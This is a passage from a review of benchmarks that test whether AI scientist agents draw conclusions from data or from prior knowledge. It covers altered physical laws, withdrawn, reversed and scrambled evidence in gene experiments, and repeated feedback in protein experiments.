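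The other five models did much worse. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, for example, went from 96.7% on the original historical laws to 58.3% on the altered ones. Across all nine models, the identification rate fell by 25 percentage points on historical laws and by 12 on recent ones. The larger drop on the familiar historical laws is some evidence that prior knowledge holds weaker models back, although longer formulas also create more chances for mistakes in copying and calculation.

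Zheng and colleagues also ran PySR, a program that evolves formulas to fit data, on their altered laws for the speed of sound. It found 83.3% of the easy laws, 25.0% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. PySR has no textbook formulas stored in it, so added complexity alone can reduce success to zero. Running it on both versions of Zhao and colleagues' laws, with the same observations, would show how much harder the altered formulas are to find.

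A better control would make the real and altered formulas equally hard. The force between two electric charges falls as 1/r², and the force between two long parallel wires falls as 1/r. An evaluator could swap the exponents, so that charges follow 1/r and wires follow 1/r². Each formula would appear once as a real law and once as an altered one, with the same input ranges and experiment budget. If agents still did worse on the altered pair, the difficulty of the formulas couldn't explain it, and the likely cause would be that the agents expected the familiar laws.

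### Choosing experiments or having more of them

GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could choose its own experiments.

| GPT-6 Astra, open discovery | Four supplied, weak | Self-chosen, weak | Four supplied, strict | Self-chosen, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, altered | 20.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, altered | 41.7% | 98.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |

The large gains are in accurate prediction. By the strict measure, there was one more success in 60 runs on historical laws and five more in 72 on recent ones, which could be luck. In nearly half of Astra's failures, it didn't recover the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models often fit the data with polynomials instead of looking for a physically motivated form.

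Astra also had many more observations when it chose its own. Its successful runs on altered recent laws mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments, and some took more than 256, while the other protocol supplied only four observations. When Zhao and colleagues compared the protocols at eight observations, Astra did better with supplied ones, meeting the weak standard on 65.3% of the altered recent laws, compared with 30.6% when it chose its own. The gain in the table therefore probably comes largely from having more data.

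The comparison at eight observations isn't fair to the self-chosen protocol either. It counts only the runs that had ended by then, and the agents didn't know they would be judged at that point. An agent that had the right law after eight experiments but ran a ninth to check it would count as a failure. A fairer test would announce the same limit under both protocols. An evaluator could also give one agent's chosen readings to a fresh copy of the model, to see whether those readings are more informative than the preset ones.

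Being free to experiment did not help every model. GPT-5.6 Terra's weak success rate on altered recent laws fell from 30.6% when it was given four observations to 5.6% when it gathered its own. Its explanations still scored 0.815 out of 1 on average, so a model can describe a law convincingly without being able to use it to make predictions.

*DiscoverPhysics* tests whether agents benefit from choosing their experiments, separately from how many they run. In some of its 22 simulated worlds, forces vary over time or come from hidden particles. An agent normally decides where to place test particles and how fast they start, but in a randomised mode the simulator picks these settings from a grid. Models with openly available weights did about as well with random experiments as with their own. They may have chosen poorly or been unable to make use of better data. The strongest agents passed about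 half of the worlds and consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension, a skill that changing an exponent in a known formula doesn't test.

### New terms in published formulas

Researchers can also alter a known law by extending it instead of contradicting it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research in six fields and built a simulator for each. Each simulator's hidden formula is a new variant of a published one. In an earthquake problem, for example, the variant adds a term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel. The agent chooses what to measure, and the readings contain noise modelled on the real data.

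An answer scores 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for that formula with most of the new terms, and 1 for the complete structure. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.5 58.3%. The other 11 models scored between 33% and 52%. A model that returned the published formula every time would score 50%, so an average near that level is weak evidence that a model found anything new. However, a model with that average could have found the complete law in some problems and failed badly in others.

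Huang and colleagues also measured how many of the published formulas the models could recall from a description of the inputs and output alone. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts matched it. All 14 models recalled 11 of the 118 formulas, and none recalled another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%, so no model could have reached 50% by recall alone. The 46 formulas that none recalled are the best place to look for learning from data. It is still useful to distinguish old terms from new ones in these formulas, since a model may derive the published part from theory and need the readings only for the added part.

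### Free exploration and false discoveries

In all these benchmarks, the agent knows that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead put 12 models into simulated rooms with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, such as a force that lifts two balls when they are close together. The agent had up to 100 turns to push, throw and move objects, and could build its own instruments. A report counted as a discovery only if it described the law correctly and the recorded experiments supported it.

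GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. Astra made two red balls collide, because a swap would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out the flip.

Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. A grader that checked only the final law would have counted those runs as successes. Astra usually failed because its claims were incomplete, even though its experiments supported them in 97.6% of runs. In one scene, it established that two red balls attracted each other but not how the attraction depended on distance.

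When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from seven runs out of 42 to 12 (28.6%), a difference that chance could produce.

The fifteenth scene had ordinary physics and served as a control, because an agent that expects strange laws everywhere may find some by luck and will also report them where none exist. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene (36.1%) because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, saw a ball roll farther on a grey floor tile after an equal push and concluded that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in its starting speed could explain the result. The judge rejected none of Astra's three reports on this scene, but three are too few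 to estimate how often it makes such mistakes.

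## Removing, scrambling or reversing the evidence

Instead of masking the text, an evaluator can leave it unchanged and alter the data by removing the decisive evidence, scrambling it, or editing it until it supports a different answer. If the agent's answer stays the same, it did not come from the data. Testing an agent on an altered law requires a simulator, but these edits work on ordinary data files, so they suit benchmarks built on real measurements.

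The simplest test is the no-data baseline, the score a model reaches when it gets the question but no evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents on 18 biology questions. Agents running Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without, so the data added only 12 percentage points. But the baseline can't show how the agents reached their answers when they had the data, because an agent that already knows an answer may still base its response on what it finds in the file.

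### Why one run is not enough

Suppose an agent calculates how active a gene is in each type of cell, reports the numbers and gives the right answer. Two agents could produce this same transcript even if only one of them would change its answer when the numbers changed. A grader who sees only the run on the original data has to score them equally, however carefully the grader reads the reasoning. Zhang and Li state this as a formal proposition and prove it with essentially this example. To tell the two agents apart, the grader needs a run on different data.

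The test looks for evidence grounding, meaning that the answer changes as it should when the evidence changes. To test for this, an evaluator has to know the correct response to every edit. The questions come from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. A simple statistic could decide the answer from the supplied data for only 22 of them. The original data did not support the official answer to four of those, which left 18 questions.

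For each question, Zhang and Li chose the statistic in advance and made three edited versions of the data. The first only shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the samples, so the answer should stay the same. The second removes the evidence for the official answer, and the third reverses it so that another option fits best. They then recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

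Agents can also notice an edit from clues outside the measurements. During development, one agent discovered a swap when it found an old file name inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way and deleted stored summaries that would still have shown the unedited values.

### One question in four versions

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Each version had 16 runs, three for each of five models and one for Biomni, a biology agent running Claude Sonnet 5.

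| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Answers from the 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Shuffled | Cells and genes reordered, samples renamed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, of which 3 said that the data did not support an answer |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 11 PECAM1, 5 PAX7 |

After PECAM1 was deleted from the file, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". That was a sensible guess, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, but it can't have come from measurements of PECAM1. All 16 runs on this version earned full marks. On the reversed version, the 11 runs that still chose PECAM1 earned full marks, and the five that followed the data earned none.

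### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To count only answers that respond to the evidence, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Write a for the agent's answer on the original data, a₋ for its answer after withdrawal and a↔ for its answer after reversal. Let c be the official answer and c′ the answer that the reversed data support. Then

EGA = Pr[ a = c, and (a₋ ≠ a or the agent flags the missing support), and a↔ = c′ ]

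A run counts toward EGA only if it meets all three conditions. In the PECAM1 example, accuracy is 100%, but only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 meet all three conditions, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%. An agent that picked one of four options at random would have an accuracy of 25% but an EGA of only about 5% (¼ × ¾ × ¼).

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flags withdrawn evidence | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
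|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | – | 28% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models in the first rows average 41%. Chance variation between runs can't explain the gap between accuracy and EGA, because shuffling the data changed answers no more often than running the same agent twice, with 98% agreement in both comparisons.

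Fewer than half of Claude's correct answers changed as they should after both edits. About a fifth stayed the same when the evidence was withdrawn but changed to match it when it was reversed, which suggests that the agent had ruled out the other options. A similar share stayed the same after both edits, which suggests recall. Zhang and Li don't take these patterns as direct observations of the agent's reasoning.

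Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires agents to say that evidence is missing, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions. For example, Opus followed 59% of the reversals, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80%. The large gap between accuracy and EGA is much better established, since it appeared for every agent.

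#### The effect of forcing a choice

After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs they stated that the question couldn't be answered from the data, and in 84% of those cases they gave the official answer anyway. They had little opportunity to abstain, because every question required them to choose one of the listed options.

Zhang and Li repeated the test with an added option for insufficient data. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence withdrawn. Credit for the official answer there fell from 77% to 31%. Much of the apparent failure on withdrawn evidence therefore came from the test format, which had not offered this option. The option made less difference on the reversed versions, where the data do support an answer. Credit for the old answer on those versions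 fell from 30% to 21%.

Asking another language model to grade the analysis did not fix the scoring. A judge given the official answer scored a run that followed reversed evidence above one that didn't only about 12% of the time. When Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the official answer wasn't enough, the rate rose to 83%.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent may ignore reversed evidence because it analyses the data badly or because it trusts what it already knows. To find out which, Zhang and Li combined the data edits with masking. In ten of the questions, they replaced every gene name with a code such as G21386, using the same code in the data, the question, the options and the background text. They also removed other gene identifiers that an agent could have recognised. The masking did not change the numbers.

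| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Credit for the official answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without names or data, the agents did about as well as random guessing. With the data but still no names, they did almost as well as before masking, and the three-point difference could be chance. Masking hurt performance far more in PhysGym, but the questions here mostly require comparing averages, which doesn't depend on knowing what a gene does.

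With the codes, the same agents followed 93% of the reversals, up from 58%. They could already analyse the edited data, so poor analysis can't explain most of the earlier failures. The two GPT models rose from 53% each to 93% and 87%. Prior knowledge is the most likely reason for the earlier failures, although Zhang and Li note that the codes also remove other cues from the text.

With the names shown, agents followed 62% of the reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data, and 57% on questions they hadn't. If knowing the answer always made an agent ignore the data, the first figure should have been lower than the second. But this comparison is between different questions, while the masking test compares results on the same question with and without masking.

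The models answered one masked question correctly 80% of the time without data because they recognised the study from its background text. Excluding that question lowers the no-data score to 22%, and the share of reversals the models followed still rises from 54% to 93%, so the question doesn't affect the conclusion.

Withdrawing the evidence had a weaker effect than one might expect. Even with the names hidden, the official answer still earned 52% of the credit. The agents' explanations show that they measured the three genes still in the file, found that none fitted, and chose the missing fourth by elimination. With coded names, an agent can reach this conclusion only by using the data, but EGA counts it as a failure to respond to the withdrawal. EGA therefore underestimates how much some agents relied on evidence. Giving all four genes the same activity, instead of deleting one, would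 prevent agents from finding the answer this way.

### When an agent should distrust the data

A scientist who finds a well-known blood vessel marker in the wrong cells will first suspect an error in the file. Ma and colleagues' swapped beam examples raised the same problem, and it is more serious here. The reversed file in the PECAM1 question has two columns swapped, so an agent that blames the labels is correct. The question also asks which gene "was used" in a published study, and editing the data can't change that.

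In another question, the researchers altered the data so that the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, appeared in the cone cells instead. Sonnet found RHO highest in cones but answered rods, saying openly that the column "looks mis-annotated" and that it was relying on known biology.

Zhang and Li accept that such distrust can be good practice but don't think it excuses most of the failures. In most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. When the reversal looked more ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only slightly more often (67%, compared with 61% overall).

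The 67% comes from seven questions, however, and the results differed sharply between them. The Claude agents followed the reversal in every run on four questions, in two thirds of runs on a fifth, and never on the other two. Two of the seven allow a second valid analysis that may give a different answer, and without them the figure is 80%. On the marker-gene questions, where the edit swapped the values of two genes, the agents followed 59% of the reversals. With so few questions this is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents accept a plausible change more readily than Zhang and Li conclude.

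The agents also had to say how well the data supported each answer, and their reports were fairly honest. They claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of those where they kept the old answer. A fairer test would ask separately what this file shows and what the agent believes about the biology. An agent that answers PAX7 to the first question and PECAM1 to the second has used the evidence and kept its judgement.

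The objection does not apply when a problem has no familiar answer. Zhang and Li also used four genetics problems with invented data. In one, Opus estimated how much the strength of a DNA loop differed between two groups. Its estimate was 1.87, and when the researchers swapped the groups, it was −1.87. Both answers were wrong, since the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, but the change of sign shows that the estimate came from the data. Across the four problems, 53% of the Claude agents' answers changed exactly as the data did. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so most of the remaining failures probably came from imprecise analysis.

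### Scrambled results in gene experiments

When an agent works in rounds, an evaluator can let it choose its experiments freely and then scramble the results it gets after each round. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) did this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* with *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), a system in which a language model picks genes to alter in living cells. A gene is a hit if altering it changes some measured property of the cell by more than a set amount. In each of five rounds, the agent sees all earlier results and picks 128 genes from more than 18,000. The researchers looked up the outcomes in published experiments.

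The scrambled version pairs each tested gene with another gene's result. The agent still sees realistic genes and results, but the list no longer shows which genes were hits, so an agent that learns from its experiments should do worse. The table shows the average number of hits, summed over five datasets.

| Model | True results | Scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 182.6 | 195.4 |
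| Qwen-2-7B | 139.0 | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265.4 | 270.4 |

All three models did slightly better with scrambled results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes from prior knowledge and ignored the feedback. Picking genes at random would have found 151.6 hits, so Qwen was doing no better than chance, and scrambling could hardly have lowered its score. Claude's result is more informative because it was well above chance.

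The true results contained something to learn in at least one dataset. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts untested cases from similar tested ones, found 147.8 hits there, while the Llama agent found 39.4. The method measured how similar genes were using Llama's internal representation of them. But it did worse than the agent on three of the other four datasets, so the feedback wasn't equally useful everywhere.

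### Newer models on the same question

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the test with newer models and different data. Their agent looks for genes that change a chosen feature of a cell's appearance when switched off. It picks 100 genes in each of ten rounds from a library of about 8,000. They ran each version of the test ten times for each of ten features. The scrambling doesn't change the number of hits in each round.

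| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw | Average hits |
|---|---|
| No results | 20.4 |
| Scrambled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results, with more measurements and a written list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Choosing genes at random found 11.0. The agent did better with true results than with scrambled ones on all ten features. Its written reasoning shows that after a hit in a group of proteins that work together, it went on to test the other members of the group. The software helped by listing the most common beginnings of the hits' names. Related genes often have similar names, so some of the gain may come from following that list.

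Scrambled results can lower a score by withholding information or by sending the agent after the wrong genes. The version without results separates these two effects, just as neutral names did for shuffled names. Agents averaged 10.9 more hits with true results than with scrambled ones, and 8.9 of those hits came from the benefit of having true results. The other two came from the harm of false results. That average harm could be due to chance, although scrambling clearly lowered the score on four features.

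The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 hits with results and 20.1 without, a difference that chance could produce. It may have drawn the right conclusions from its results but been unable to act on them, because 45% of the genes it proposed with feedback weren't in the library and the software replaced unusable choices with random genes. For Sonnet 4.6, the share of proposed genes missing from the library was 9%. Wainrib and colleagues point out that the newer model also differs in knowledge and reasoning, so they can't attribute its success to the smaller share of unusable genes alone.

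#### A smaller gain on more screens

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 20 gene experiments, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. They removed the results instead of scrambling them, and kept only the list of genes already tested. The scores show how many times more hits a model found than random selection would.

| Model | With results | Without results | Gain |
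|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 14% |

Every model scored higher when given results, but achieved most of its score without them. The gain for Sonnet 4.6 in the previous study was 44%. The gains may differ partly because Edwards and colleagues kept only experiments in which a language model could already predict some hits from the description, which favours prior knowledge.

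The results contained more information than these models used. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier experiments to choose genes based on the results so far. When Gemini made the first three choices and the network made the other seven, the score rose from 4.71 to 5.67. Some of that gain comes from what the network learned about genes from the earlier experiments, but seeing results also helped the network more than it helped the language models.

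#### Why the studies disagree

Wainrib and colleagues suggest three reasons why Gupta and colleagues found no effect: weaker models, data with less to learn from, and too few runs. Too few runs is an unlikely explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the five datasets, it found one fewer hit with true results than with scrambled ones, with a rough 95% interval for the difference of −5 to +3. It found about 53 hits per dataset, so a gain of 8% from true results would have been about four hits, just outside that interval, and a gain of 44% would have been about 23 hits, far outside it.

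The data probably matter. Gupta and colleagues gave the agent four rounds of feedback before its last choice and let it test under 4% of the genes. Wainrib and colleagues gave it nine rounds and let it test about 12%, so it had far more room to follow up a hit. But the data can't be the whole explanation. Edwards and colleagues found that the newer models did gain on average across 20 experiments, five of which come from two publications that also supplied data to Gupta and colleagues. Better models are therefore probably part of the explanation too. Running Sonnet 4.6 on the original five datasets with the original prompts would test this directly.

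### Decisions and final scores

The number of hits is an indirect measure of whether an agent uses its results, because an agent can change its choices without finding more hits. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices directly. In its main test, GPT-6 Astra reads a record of 24 past trials and chooses among four ways of collecting training data. One version of the record swaps the scores between the options. Another moves each option, together with its score, to a new place in the list.

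Swapping scores between options changed the model's choices, but reordering the list while keeping each option with its score did not. The model was therefore using the link between option and score. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Xu and colleagues ran every version twice and subtracted this variation. If two versions led to different choices 30% of the time and two identical runs differed 10% of the time, the effect would be 20 percentage points. In a longer test where the agent planned a series of experiments, false past scores led it to explore the wrong options, and it ended with a worse result even though it was collecting new measurements.

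### Repeated advice in protein experiments

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) at first appears to support the older finding. It uses 36 sets of measurements of how single mutations affect a protein. A statistical program learns to predict the effect of untested mutations, starting with 96 measurements and receiving 96 more in each of six rounds. After each round, Claude Opus 5 reads a report on the program's errors and can change the program's settings, including the rule for choosing what to measure next.

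Zeng and Luo compared this with a version in which Claude gives advice only once, in the first round. They measured how well the program ranked unseen mutations, using a rescaled correlation z = artanh(ρ), where ρ is the rank correlation between predicted and true effects. With repeated advice, z was 0.011 lower (95% interval −0.028 to +0.007). The share of the best mutations that the program found was almost the same in both versions, at about 39%. They conclude that they detected no benefit but haven't shown the two versions to be equivalent. In this set-up, the interval makes it unlikely that repeated advice raises z by more than 0.007, or ρ by more than about 0.005.

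This doesn't contradict the gene experiments, because Zeng and Luo made a different comparison. They didn't scramble or withhold any measurements. In both versions, the statistical program learned from all 672 measurements, and Claude read a report based on the first 96. The versions differed only in whether Claude also saw later reports, which summarised the program's errors but didn't list the result for each mutation. In the gene experiments, only the language model could learn from the results, so withholding them removed all the feedback.
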